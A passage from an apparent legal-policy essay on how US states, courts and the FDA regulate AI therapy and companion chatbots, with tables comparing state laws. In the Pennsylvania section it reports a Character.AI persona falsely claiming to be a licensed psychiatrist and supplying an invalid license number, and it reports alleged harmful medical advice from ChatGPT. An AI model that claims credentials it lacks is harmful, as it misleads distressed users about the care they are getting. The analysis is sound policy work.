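Makers of dedicated therapy apps have had less room to argue that the act does not apply to them. Slingshot AI stopped offering its app, Ash, in Illinois soon after the act passed. The ban's first effect was therefore to remove a product designed for mental health while leaving in place the general-purpose chatbots that more people use for it.

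### Banning the service or banning the claim

Other states have followed Illinois, though not all in the same way. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) lists new laws in Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, following laws in Illinois and Nevada in 2025. Four of the five new laws restrict providing mental health services without a licensed professional. Tennessee's instead prohibits developing or deploying a system that advertises or represents itself as a qualified mental health professional. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* reports that Idaho enacted a similar ban the same week. Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health* reports that Nebraska has barred conversational AI services from representing themselves as designed to provide professional mental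 health care.

California already prohibited unlicensed people from using titles and phrases that imply a health care license. AB 489, in force since January 2026, applies those prohibitions to companies that develop or deploy AI. It covers both their advertising and the AI's responses to users, and professional boards can enforce it.

Nevada's AB 406 combines the two approaches. It prohibits a company from claiming that its system can provide professional mental health care or that one of its personas is a therapist. It also prohibits offering a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional care if a human did it. Illinois left open whether its law covers general-purpose chatbots, but Nevada's wording excludes them from this second prohibition. The maximum penalty is $15,000 per violation.

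Colorado passed its law in June 2026, two months after losing *Chiles*. The Colorado General Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026) allows professionals to use AI for therapeutic communication with a client only while they take part in real time. The act's definition of therapeutic communication excludes general wellness guidance that does not address a specific mental health concern (*House Bill 26-1195*). A sponsor quoted by Digital Health Insights said the law prohibits using AI to provide therapy independently.

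Suppose Mara tells a chatbot that she has felt empty for weeks, and it replies that this sounds like depression and gives her a month of daily exercises to treat it. The laws would probably treat that reply as follows.

| Law | The chatbot claims no license | The chatbot adds that it is a licensed therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois and Maine | Unlawful on the broad reading of "therapy", lawful on the narrow one | Probably unlawful, since the company can hardly deny offering therapy |
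| Colorado | At risk, because the reply addresses a specific condition | At greater risk, for the same reason as in Illinois |
| Nevada | Lawful, unless the company specifically programmed the system for such care | Unlawful |
| Tennessee | Lawful | Unlawful |
| California (AB 489) | Lawful, unless the wording implies licensed care | Unlawful |

The exercises are the same in both columns, so a ban on false claims does nothing to improve them. But it is much easier to obey than a ban on unlicensed therapy. A developer can train a model never to claim a license and test whether the training worked, while no one can say exactly when comfort becomes treatment. A ban on false claims is also easier to defend in court, because falsely claiming a license resembles fraud and the state does not have to decide what anyone may say about grief or depression.

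The laws also differ in who can enforce them. Maine treats violations as unfair trade practices. Tennessee lets private individuals sue under its consumer protection statute, according to AI Law Wiki's *Maine LD 2082 AI Mental Health Ban 2026*.

### Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI

In the most prominent licensing case against a chatbot company, Pennsylvania's Department of State and its medical board sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, on May 1, 2026. They sued under the state's decades-old Medical Practice Act rather than any of these new laws. No court has found the allegations in the department's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) to be true.

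An investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account with a government email address and searched the site for "psychiatry". The search returned many characters, and the investigator chose Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By mid-April, users had interacted with this character about 45,500 times.

The investigator wrote of feeling sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When the investigator asked whether it could assess if medication might help, the character replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." It claimed to have studied at Imperial College London, to have practiced for seven years, and to be registered as a psychiatrist in Britain. The investigator then asked about a license in Pennsylvania. Emilie said it had one, mentioned a stint in Philadelphia,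 and gave a license number that was not valid for practicing medicine in the state.

The Medical Practice Act forbids people without a license to practice medicine, purport to practice it, or use a title such as "physician" to present themselves as authorized to practice. The state needs to prove only one of these and need not show that anyone was hurt. It asked the court to order the company to stop, but did not ask for damages. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI* says the state also sought a preliminary injunction, which would apply during the case. The state had already set up a 12-member task force on chatbots and unlicensed practice, and a website where residents can report them.

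Character Technologies responds that its characters are fictional, that people use them for role-play, and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer. The law firm Dechert summarizes part of the defense as arguing that someone who has been told a conversation is fiction cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it. That would be a good answer to a suit for damages, but it is weaker here because the statute does not require reliance or injury.

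The fiction argument still has some force, because an actor who plays a doctor on television does not practice medicine. A user also wrote the character, so the state has to attribute Emilie's claims to a company that did not choose them. But television viewers can't ask the actor whether the license is real. The investigator asked a factual question with a checkable answer, and the product gave a false answer and invented evidence to support it. An order that made characters drop the role whenever someone sincerely asked about their qualifications would leave most of the fiction intact. New York's Senate passed a bill in May 2026 that, Dechert reports, would prevent chatbot operators from escaping liability by telling users that they were talking to a machine.

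No ruling on Pennsylvania's allegations had been reported by early December 2026. The company had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy protection on October 12, citing high costs and potential litigation liabilities. Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company, with an exception for states enforcing their regulatory powers, so the filing did not by itself end the case.

Two days later, a coalition of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court what conditions they wanted any buyer to meet. These included removing characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or attorneys (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). Rijo (2026), in *Character.AI sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of the states' nine conditions in the standard contract that the company drew up for bidders in November. A court order approving the sale could still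 impose them.

On December 2, Character Technologies named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC the winning bidder for the platform, with a bid of just over $32 million. The buyer intends to keep the service running and has promised to maintain its safety standards, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8. Unlike a therapist's license, which belongs to one person and can't be sold, the product may change hands before anyone has decided whether it broke the law. Character Technologies wants to sell its assets free of existing claims as far as the law allows (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). The buyer might then owe nothing for Emilie's past conversations, but Pennsylvania could bring the same charge if, under the new owner, the characters kept claiming to be licensed.

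### Private suits over unlicensed practice

Individuals have begun to accuse OpenAI of the same thing. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy who died in 2026 have sued in California. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medication that kept their daughter alive, and that this amounted to practicing medicine without a license. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* covers another suit, in which the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT violated California law by advising him on mental health treatment.

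The epilepsy case resembles Mara's question about her antidepressant. Neither plaintiff seems to need to show that ChatGPT claimed to be a doctor. They allege that it did a doctor's work, which a law like Tennessee's would not cover.

A plaintiff who proves unlicensed practice can still lose a negligence case. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient became paralyzed after treatment by a chiropractor without a medical license. New York's highest court held that the missing license did not prove carelessness, because the licensing statute existed to protect the public from unskilled treatment and the patient still had to show that this treatment was unskilled. New York's legislature later made unlicensed medical practice evidence of negligence when it causes an injury. Courts elsewhere disagree about how much weight to give such a violation. Even where courts give it great weight, a plaintiff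 has to prove that the advice caused the harm. If ChatGPT gave the daughter the same schedule that a neurologist would have given, the lack of a license would matter much less.

OpenAI raised another defense in a case about law rather than medicine. In *Nippon Life Insurance Co. v. OpenAI*, an insurer alleges that ChatGPT practiced law by advising a claimant and drafting dozens of her court filings. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is a tool, not a "person", and so cannot practice law. This is probably true of ChatGPT, but the plaintiff can argue that OpenAI itself practiced law through it. Escher and colleagues observe that courts, with some exceptions, look at the function someone performed rather than the medium they used. Illinois avoided the problem by forbidding corporations to provide therapy "through the use of" AI.

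Some suits over medical advice can proceed without a claim that the company practiced without a license. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, made him delay treatment until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The harm he describes would be the same if doctors had never needed licenses. A licensing claim mainly helps plaintiffs by giving the court a clear rule to apply to the company when no professional standard has been written for software.

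### Approving the software instead of licensing a person

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, could keep untested therapy off the market by examining the product instead of requiring a licensed human in each conversation. This approach suits software in some respects, because a company can run the same model through thousands of test conversations before release, which no licensing board could do with a therapist. But companies replace their models every few months, and an approval applies to the version the agency examined.

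Under federal law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease or other condition. Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA judges intent largely by what the maker says about the product, so an app sold as a treatment for depression is a device, and a general-purpose chatbot that gives the same exercises probably is not. As in Nevada, a company can reduce its legal burden by claiming less for its product.

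The FDA had authorized a few mental health apps before 2025. One of them, Rejoyn, is a prescription app that takes adults with depression through fixed exercises alongside their medication. None of the authorized products used generative AI. On November 6, 2025, the agency asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts that gives advice but cannot approve devices, how it should evaluate products that did. The discussion centered on a hypothetical prescription chatbot that would give therapy to adults whom a doctor had diagnosed with major depression. The FDA then asked what would change if people could buy the chatbot without a prescription or if the users were children. Members wanted clinicians to stay involved and wanted makers to plan for suicidal users.

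In December 2025 the FDA announced TEMPO, a pilot program that lets selected companies supply digital devices for certain chronic conditions, including behavioral health conditions, and collect evidence on them before full authorization. The agency's guidance on wellness products, revised in January 2026, leaves low-risk tools for relaxation and stress management largely unregulated. Neither the program nor the guidance requires a company to seek approval for a general-purpose chatbot just because people use it as a therapist.

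The cost of approval can push careful companies out of the market. Woebot Health, which had built one of the first therapy chatbots, closed its app in June 2025. Its founder, the psychologist Alison Darcy, mainly blamed the expense and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. People had written the app's replies in advance, while general-purpose chatbots that composed their own replies needed no authorization.

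States that reserve therapy for licensed professionals could still allow some uses of AI. Maine's law exempts AI interventions used only in approved research or authorized by federal health agencies, according to the law firm Orrick, and Vermont's also exempts approved research. These exemptions let researchers test whether a product works, which a complete ban would prevent.

Approval could also reduce a company's liability to injured users. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that when a device has passed the FDA's most demanding review, federal law blocks most state-law claims that it should have been safer. Devices that pass an easier review generally don't get this protection, and a therapy chatbot might well take the easier route. If one did pass the most demanding review, an injured patient could find it harder to sue its maker than to sue the maker of an unapproved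 chatbot.

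## The view that chatbots should meet the standards for coaches and peer supporters

Life coaches, peer support workers and crisis line counselors help people through divorce, addiction or depression without a clinical license. The law generally allows this as long as they leave treatment to licensed professionals. On this view, chatbot companies should meet the standards that these helpers follow. Those standards would be stricter than what *Nally* required of the pastors and less strict than what Illinois requires of a therapist. They would also fit what most people seem to want from a chatbot, which is to talk something through.

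### Coaching without a license

Anyone in the United States can call themselves a life coach. *Sunrise Review Life Coaching* (2024), by OPLR, the Utah office that advises legislators on which occupations to license, found no state that required a license for the work. Utah does license "behavioral health coaches", a separate occupation it created in 2024, so an unlicensed coach there may not use that title.

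Coaches break the law when they practice therapy, and states differ in how clearly they define it. The Colorado Revised Statutes exempt coaches who have coach-specific training, serve clients only as coaches, and do not practice psychotherapy. But the statutes define psychotherapy to include "counseling in a professional relationship", which could describe much coaching.

Utah's definition is more specific. The state's *Mental Health Professional Practice Act* reserves the treatment or prevention of mental illness and emotional disorders for licensed professionals, with a few exemptions. The reserved work includes diagnosing someone, giving an opinion on whether an existing diagnosis is valid, prescribing a treatment plan, and treating "interpersonal dysfunction". Claiming to have the skills for any of this also counts as practicing therapy. A coach could help Mara plan her week, but one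 who told her that her doctor had wrongly diagnosed her with depression would probably break the law, even without suggesting a treatment.

Friends and relatives may give such advice if they are unpaid and the relationship is not commercial. A chatbot company could hardly claim that exemption, even for a free product. It could argue that the licensing rule applies only to an "individual", which the act defines as a natural person. But the act gives suppliers of mental health chatbots a defense against charges of unlawful practice, which they would not need if they could never face such charges.

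Coaches have also written rules for themselves. The best-known accrediting body, the International Coaching Federation (ICF), offers credentials that require 60 to 200 hours of coaching education. The first standard in the ICF's *Insights and Considerations for Ethics* (2020) requires coaches to make sure, by the end of the first meeting, that clients understand what coaching is and the limits of confidentiality. The 2020 code gave court orders and imminent danger to the client or others as examples of reasons to disclose confidential information. The ICF also expects coaches to know how coaching differs from psychotherapy and to refer clients to other professionals when appropriate. The National Board for Health and Wellness Coaching's *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* similarly calls for certified health and wellness coaches to encourage a change when another coach or resource would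 serve the client better.

These codes bind only people who choose to join or seek certification. The ICF can expel a coach or withdraw a credential, but it cannot stop the coach from working.

### Utah's review of life coaching

Utah began to look closely at coaching after a child abuse case. Jodi Hildebrandt, a mental health counselor whom the state had licensed since 2005, pleaded guilty in December 2023 to four counts of aggravated child abuse, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *Default Order* (2024). The victims were children of her partner in a life coaching business. In the years before her conviction, she removed references to therapy from her website and marketed herself as a life coach. A former client told reporters that Hildebrandt had described this as a way around therapists' ethical rules, according to the news organization ProPublica.

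In 2024 a Utah state senator proposed a compulsory register of life coaches. The bill did not pass, and two senators asked OPLR to study the question. The office found about 220 coaches who advertised online in Utah, using more than 100 titles and descriptions of their expertise. It judged that about 40% might be offering therapy, and only about one in ten of those held a therapist's license.

OPLR also surveyed every licensed therapist in the state, and 23% responded. About a third of the respondents had seen at least one client who reported harm by a life coach or similar practitioner. The harms included mistaken diagnoses, poor handling of suicidal clients, and sexual relationships. OPLR treated the result as an upper bound because therapists who worried about coaches were more likely to answer. The survey also could not show how often coaching does harm, since clients who were happy with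 a coach had less reason to see a therapist.

OPLR recommended against licensing coaches because it could not define coaching clearly enough and found no special danger in coaching that did not deal with mental illness. It also rejected a voluntary register because the least ethical coaches would not sign up, and incompetent coaches who did could advertise themselves as "state-registered". Instead, OPLR proposed defining therapy more clearly and funding investigators to look for violations without waiting for complaints.

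The legislature adopted a clearer definition in SB 48, which took effect in May 2025, according to KSL's *New law aims to crack down on unlicensed life coaches practicing mental health therapy*. The law set no minimum standards for coaches and provided no immediate money to hire investigators. It created an enforcement fund, but the money comes from fines for unlicensed therapy. ProPublica found that the state had cited only 25 people for such practice in the previous decade, with fines totaling just over $10,000.

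### Peer support

Peer support workers help people with mental illness or addiction by drawing on their own experience of it, or of caring for a family member who has it. They share what helped them, run groups, and help people find housing, treatment and other services. They do not diagnose or treat anyone. Unlike coaching, peer support has public certification, and 49 of the 50 states run or endorse certification programs.

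The requirements range from under 25 hours of training to 480. To bring them closer together, the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), a federal agency, published the *National Model Standards for Peer Support Certification* (Awadalla, 2023), which states may adopt or ignore. The standards recommend 40 to 60 hours of training on subjects that include ethics, crisis response and suicide prevention, followed by an examination, preferably with role-play and case studies. They also recommend that states requiring supervised work ask for no more than 120 hours of it. Under the standards, applicants should describe their own experience and what they did to cope, but should not need a high school diploma.

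The standards recommend a code of ethics that certified peer workers write and every applicant signs. The code should cover the limits of the role, personal boundaries, conflicts of interest, confidentiality and mandatory reporting, such as of child abuse. Anyone should be able to report a breach anonymously, and an impartial panel of peer workers should review the report. Clients of certified peer workers would then have somewhere to complain, which coaches' clients often lack.

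Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, adds conditions that focus on clinical oversight. In a 2007 letter, the federal agency that runs it told states that they could cover peer support if a competent mental health professional supervised the worker, the service was part of an individual care plan, and the worker had completed the state's training and certification. SAMHSA's standards, which aim to keep peer support from turning into a junior form of therapy, instead recommend supervisors who have been peer workers themselves.

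### How crisis lines handle danger

Volunteers and paid staff with no clinical license also answer calls, texts and chats at 988, the national suicide and crisis line. Their organizations have to meet requirements that few coaches face. 988 Lifeline (2025) generally requires local centers to have accreditation and liability insurance that covers volunteers and staff for at least $1 million per occurrence.

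A counselor has to find out how close a person is to acting on suicidal thoughts. The network's 2007 assessment standards directed counselors to ask about the wish to die, the ability and intent to act on it, and anything that might hold the person back, such as family or plans for the future. *988 policies and procedures*, from the local organization Mental Health Minnesota, sorts the answers into three levels of risk. A person with suicidal thoughts but no plan is at low risk, one with a plan but no immediate intention is at moderate risk, and one who will probably act soon or has already begun is at high risk. Mara's message in the sixth week would put her at low risk under this scheme, unless a few questions revealed more.

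Counselors first try to agree with the person on a way to stay safe. 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy 2024 Supplemental Guide* (2024) instructs them to document those efforts before they send help against someone's will. Under its *988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), counselors must request emergency services, with or without consent, if the person has begun an attempt, or is at imminent risk and cannot or will not cooperate. The line's public explanation applies the same approach to people who are about to harm someone else.

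SAMHSA, which funds the 988 line, has said that fewer than 2% of calls lead to emergency services being sent, including cases where the caller agrees. The share is much higher among callers in the greatest danger. Madelyn Gould and colleagues (2016) studied reports on 491 calls, made before the line switched to the 988 number, from people whom counselors had judged to be at imminent risk. Counselors got the caller's cooperation in about 76% of these calls and sent emergency services without it in about 25%.

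Critics object to sending anyone to a caller without the caller's consent. *The Problem With 988* (2024), by Trans Lifeline, which runs its own peer hotline, calls for ending the practice. When the 988 network revised its policy in December 2022, a former crisis line director told Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, that the new version was "not that different" in practice.

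### An honest description of the role

The easiest duty to carry over to chatbots is telling people what kind of help they are getting. Before Mara's first personal conversation, the company would have to tell her in plain words that the chatbot is software, cannot diagnose or treat her, and makes mistakes. The chatbot would also have to answer truthfully whenever she asked about its qualifications.

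Colorado's 2026 law on AI therapy already comes close to this approach. It exempts coaching, journaling, goal setting and other wellness tools from its restrictions if they do not diagnose or treat mental health disorders and they clearly disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care. A company that meets these conditions can therefore offer an AI coach without involving a therapist.

Coaching is a better model for chatbots than peer support because a coach doesn't need to have had the client's illness. A peer worker qualifies through lived experience, which Illinois's exception for peer support also requires, and a chatbot has never been depressed or stayed sober for a year. If it told Mara "I've been where you are", it would falsely claim that experience. It could still pass on what people in recovery have written, provided that it made clear whose experience it was describing.

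### Testing and supervision

A language model can't meaningfully complete forty hours of training, but it can be examined. The role-play that SAMHSA recommends could be adapted into simulated conversations in which a user hides a relapse, asks about medication or slowly becomes suicidal, and clinicians and peer workers could grade the replies. Some of these tests would have to extend over weeks of stored conversation to resemble Mara's case, because a model that handles one hard message well might still do badly after two months of agreeing with her.

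As with an FDA approval, a pass would apply only to the version tested, so the company would have to repeat the examination after every significant update. If the company knew the questions, it could also keep adjusting the model until it passed, without making it any better at handling new situations. SAMHSA's standards let applicants retake an examination up to three times before they may have to repeat the training. For chatbots, an outside examiner who kept the questions secret and changed them would be a better safeguard than a limit on retakes.

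Utah offers suppliers of mental health chatbots a defense against a charge of unlawful practice. To use it, they must file a written policy with the state's licensing division and follow it. The policy must describe how the supplier involves licensed therapists in development and review, and how it regularly tests the chatbot to ensure that its output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed professional. Suppliers have to meet this standard only if they want the defense, but it is far higher than Utah's standard for life coaches, who need no training.

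Supervision is harder to apply to chatbots because of their scale. A peer worker's supervisor can discuss individual clients. If one clinician could review 50 conversations a day, a product with a million emotional conversations a day would need 20,000 clinicians to review them all. Reviewing a random 1% would take 200 clinicians, which a large company could afford, but the reviewers would almost certainly miss Mara. Human review would also expose private conversations to strangers.

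The company could instead have clinicians supervise the model's general behavior. They would write the rules for difficult subjects, read sample conversations from users who had agreed to it, and investigate serious failures. A correction to a model can reach every user within days, whereas correcting a peer worker improves one person's practice. A bad correction would spread just as fast, so the clinicians would need authority to delay or reverse an update.

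### Referral and emergencies

A coach who stays within the role has to know when to refer a client to someone else. A chatbot's company would have to set those limits in advance. When Mara asks about stopping her antidepressant, the chatbot should send her to the person who prescribed it, and it should direct a user with suicidal thoughts to a crisis line or a clinician. Several states have written crisis rules for chatbots, but the duty to refer would also cover less urgent problems, such as an eating disorder or months of poor sleep.

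A human helper can refer someone and then step back, but Mara's chatbot will be available the next night whether or not she called anyone. She may find it easier to keep talking to it than to wait six weeks for an appointment. A useful duty would therefore require the chatbot to ask later whether she got help and what made it difficult. A coach would remember to ask, but a chatbot needs the product's memory feature to follow up. If Mara can erase the memory or start a new conversation, the chatbot may respond to her tenth mention of suicide as if it were the first.

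The 988 rules on emergency services fit a general-purpose chatbot less well. Someone who contacts a crisis line has chosen a service meant mainly to prevent suicide, while Mara may have opened the chatbot to draft an email. A crisis counselor is also a trained person who can question the caller and look for a less drastic option before sending emergency services. A company that relied on automatic flags alone would be using the most intrusive part of the 988 procedure without the steps meant to make it rare. It could more sensibly offer to connect Mara directly to a 988 counselor, who would then follow the line's rules.

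### Confidentiality with stated exceptions

ICF coaches explain the limits of confidentiality before the client has said much. A chatbot company would have to do the same, and a clause deep in its terms of use would not be enough. Mara would need to know on the first night who can read her messages, how long the company keeps them, whether it trains models on them, and what might lead it to contact the police. She could then decide what to say before she wrote about Daniel.

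Neither coaches nor chatbot companies can generally promise the legal privilege that often keeps a therapist's conversations out of court. Colorado's law forbids claims, including in a chatbot's own replies, that would lead a reasonable user to expect privacy comparable to a therapist's. But a coach may keep a page of notes from each session, while the company may hold every word Mara typed, so the same promise of confidentiality covers much more material that the company could lose or hand over.

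### Whether light rules protect anyone

Critics of this view can cite Utah, where state officials received about one complaint a month about life coaches and often could do little. The Salt Lake Tribune's *When Utah therapists lose their licenses, some turn to life coaching instead* (2024) describes a woman who told the head of professional licensing that a coach "did a lot of damage to me" and was upset that his office could not act. ProPublica and the Tribune looked at 43 therapists whose licenses the state had revoked or denied since 2010, or who had let suspended licenses expire. About a third appeared to have kept working in mental health, some as life coaches. A company that had to withdraw a therapy product could similarly relabel it as a coach.

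Defenders of lighter rules can answer that Hildebrandt held a license throughout, so licensing did not protect the children she abused. They can add that coaches help people whom therapists have no time to see. One coach for parents and teenagers told Utah legislators that without coaching, her clients would have to turn to an overburdened profession. Even if both points are right, the woman who complained to the licensing office still needed an agency with the power to investigate the coach.

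Chatbots would be easier to police than coaches. Utah had to search several websites to find 220 coaches, many of them working alone, while a few large companies run the chatbots that most people use. A regulator could test those chatbots without waiting for complaints, and the companies have records to inspect and money to pay fines. The duties could stay modest if a public body enforced them.

Even without a new law, these standards might help Mara in a negligence suit. Courts often accept a trade's customs and written standards as evidence of reasonable care, though not as conclusive evidence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for failing to carry working radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though few tugs carried them. Mara's lawyer could cite the coaching and peer support codes to argue that explaining the role and referring people elsewhere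 are ordinary precautions for anyone who invites people to confide in them. The company would reply that it never joined those trades, and a judge would have to decide whether the comparison was close enough for a jury to hear.

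## The view that chatbots must disclose what they are and follow a crisis protocol

A legislature can write the duties for chatbots into law, so that judges don't have to decide which profession a chatbot resembles. On this view, the duties should depend on what a system does in conversation, regardless of what its maker calls it. A company whose chatbot talks like a person must tell users that it is software. The company must also have a crisis protocol, which is a set procedure for responding to signs of suicide or self-harm and usually includes referring the user to a crisis line.

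Supporters value these rules because companies can learn what the law requires before anyone gets hurt. The rules also burden companies so little that, under Learned Hand's inequality, even a small chance of preventing a death would justify them. A regulator can check whether a chatbot makes a referral by sending it a message and reading the reply. A duty to refer is also among the easier rules for a state to defend after *Chiles*.

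Lawmakers have taken up the idea quickly. By March 18, 2026, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) had counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, plus three federal proposals.

### Seven state laws

The first of these laws was the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), or HB 452, which regulates chatbots that people might take for a source of therapy. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), or SB 243, took effect in January 2026. The Washington Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) and the Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) followed that spring. The Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* (2026) and the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) are nearly identical, though Nebraska's also regulates data about farms.

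| Law | Systems covered | Main duties | Enforcement | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 452 | Chatbots whose conversations resemble therapy and that, by the supplier's account or a reasonable person's belief, can help treat or manage mental health conditions | Disclose AI before first use, after seven days away and whenever asked; limits on advertising and data sharing | State consumer protection division; up to $2,500 per violation | May 7, 2025 |
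| New York | Systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship | Disclose at the start (at most daily) and every three hours; detect suicidal or self-harm messages and refer | Attorney general; up to $15,000 per day | November 5, 2025 |
| California SB 243 | Systems capable of meeting a user's social needs through human-like conversation | Disclose if a reasonable person would be misled; protocol against suicide and self-harm content, with referral; break reminders for known minors | Injured users; $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater | January 1, 2026 |
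| Washington HB 2225 | Systems able to sustain a relationship through human-like conversation | Disclose at the start and every three hours (hourly for minors); detect and refer; no manipulative engagement of minors | Attorney general and injured users, under the Consumer Protection Act | January 1, 2027 |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Much the same as New York | Disclose if a reasonable person would believe it human; refer to 988; intervene further if suicidal messages continue; extra limits for minors | Injured users; $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater | January 1, 2027 |
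| Idaho | Public services that primarily simulate human conversation | Disclose if a reasonable person would be misled; refer users who mention suicide; extra limits for minors | Attorney general; $1,000 per violation up to $500,000, or actual damages if greater | July 1, 2027 |
| Nebraska | Same as Idaho, with slightly different exemptions | Same as Idaho, plus self-harm | Attorney general; at least $1,000 per violation up to $500,000, plus actual damages | July 1, 2027 |

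In all seven states the duties fall on the deployer, even if it only rents the model. Idaho and Nebraska expressly exempt the model's developer when another company runs the service. Washington's definition of an operator also includes anyone who "controls access to" the chatbot, which might cover a developer that can cut off its customers' access.

### Whether the laws cover general-purpose chatbots

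*Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) distinguishes definitions based on what a system can do from those based on how it behaves. California and Washington use the first kind, and Gluck thinks their wording may cover tutors and general assistants. California exempts bots "used only for" purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. A chatbot that people use for both spreadsheets and advice about heartbreak is unlikely to qualify, because of the word "only". Mara's chatbot, which remembers two months of her life, probably falls under both laws, although a company that switched off the memory feature could argue that its product no longer sustains a relationship.

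Washington's definition may even cover products that most people wouldn't consider companions. *As chatbots go mainstream, new laws proliferate*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that a company could bring its chatbot under the law by using it to build brand loyalty.

New York and Oregon require more before a system counts as a companion. Under the New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, it must remember past conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. Mara's chatbot remembers past conversations and keeps up a personal dialogue. If it ends a reply about work by asking whether she still feels lonely, a court might find that it asks unprompted questions about emotions as well. The company would answer that it designed a general tool, not a simulated relationship. New York also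 exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, which gives the company a decent argument. Oregon exempts software only if it operates "solely" for such purposes.

The Idaho and Nebraska acts do not require any relationship, so they fit general-purpose chatbots best. But both exempt a chatbot that is a feature of another kind of application. An assistant built into a social media app might fall outside the acts, even if teenagers confide in it just as readily.

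Whether Utah's law covers a chatbot depends on what a reasonable person would believe the product can do. The disclaimer in Mara's terms of use helps the company's case, but weeks of replies offering to help with her depression would weaken it.

### What the laws require in a conversation

Under New York's *Notifications* (2026) section, Mara would get about sixty notices over her two months, one each night, if the law covers her chatbot. In California, Oregon, Idaho and Nebraska she might never see one, because those states require a notice to adults only where a reasonable person would think they were talking to a human, and Mara knows she opened a chatbot.

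Her message about suicide in the sixth week would trigger a referral in every state but Utah, if the law covers the product. New York's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires reasonable efforts to detect such messages. Washington also requires companies to look for signs of eating disorders, while Idaho's protocol mentions only suicidal ideation.

Only Oregon has a rule for users who keep talking about suicide after seeing the crisis line number. The company must use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how the chatbot intervenes further. Gluck points out that the act does not define this intervention, so it is unclear whether a careful follow-up question would be enough or the company would have to bring in a person.

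California's wording could push companies the other way. They must maintain a protocol "for preventing the production of suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content", and from July 2027 they must report their protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation". The legally safest response would be for the chatbot to show a crisis line number and drop the subject, which is a poor way to treat someone who has just confided in it. LegiScan's *CA SB300* (2026) records that a bill to amend the section containing the protocol cleared an Assembly committee 12 to 1 in July 2026.

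The laws protect minors much more fully than adults. Washington forbids techniques that prolong a minor's emotional relationship with a chatbot, such as excessive praise, encouragement to keep secrets from parents, and simulated loneliness when the minor tries to leave. Oregon forbids reward schedules meant to maximize a minor's time with the chatbot. New York legislators have proposed their own ban in the *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors*. None of these limits on flattery and dependence would apply to Mara, who is an adult.

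Utah's law mainly regulates data sharing and advertising. A supplier may not sell users' messages or share them with third parties. It may share health information with a contractor that helps run the product, if both follow federal health privacy rules. It must label any advertisement in a conversation, and it may not use what a person types to decide which products to advertise to them. If the law covered Mara's chatbot, the supplier could not use her messages about depression to target her with an ad for a sleep aid.

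Utah's HB 452 makes a crisis protocol one of the conditions of a defense against charges of unlawful practice, but does not otherwise require one. To use the defense, a supplier must have a written policy that provides for involving therapists and testing the product. The policy must also describe how the supplier responds in real time to acute danger and how it puts users' mental health ahead of engagement and profit. The supplier must keep records of the underlying model and training data, and must have been following the policy when the alleged violation occurred. The defense does not cover breaches of the advertising and data rules or negligence suits by injured users.

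### Fines and lawsuits

The penalties differ more than the duties do. New York's *Enforcement* (2025) section would let a court impose almost $5.5 million for a year of violations, with the money going to suicide prevention. Idaho and Nebraska cap civil penalties at $500,000, which a company would reach after 500 violations at $1,000 each, though larger actual damages could raise the total. A big company may well prefer a broad law with predictable fines to a narrow one that lets users sue. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1185* (2026) lists a Google representative among those who testified in favor of an earlier bill to adopt the act.

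Oregon relies entirely on users to enforce its law, because the attorney general has no power to do so, according to Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*. In both Oregon and California, users must show that the violation injured them, so not everyone who wasn't shown a required notice can collect the $1,000 minimum. Neither statute defines what counts as a single violation. Washington sets no minimum award, but a court may triple a plaintiff's actual damages and make the company pay the legal fees, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026).

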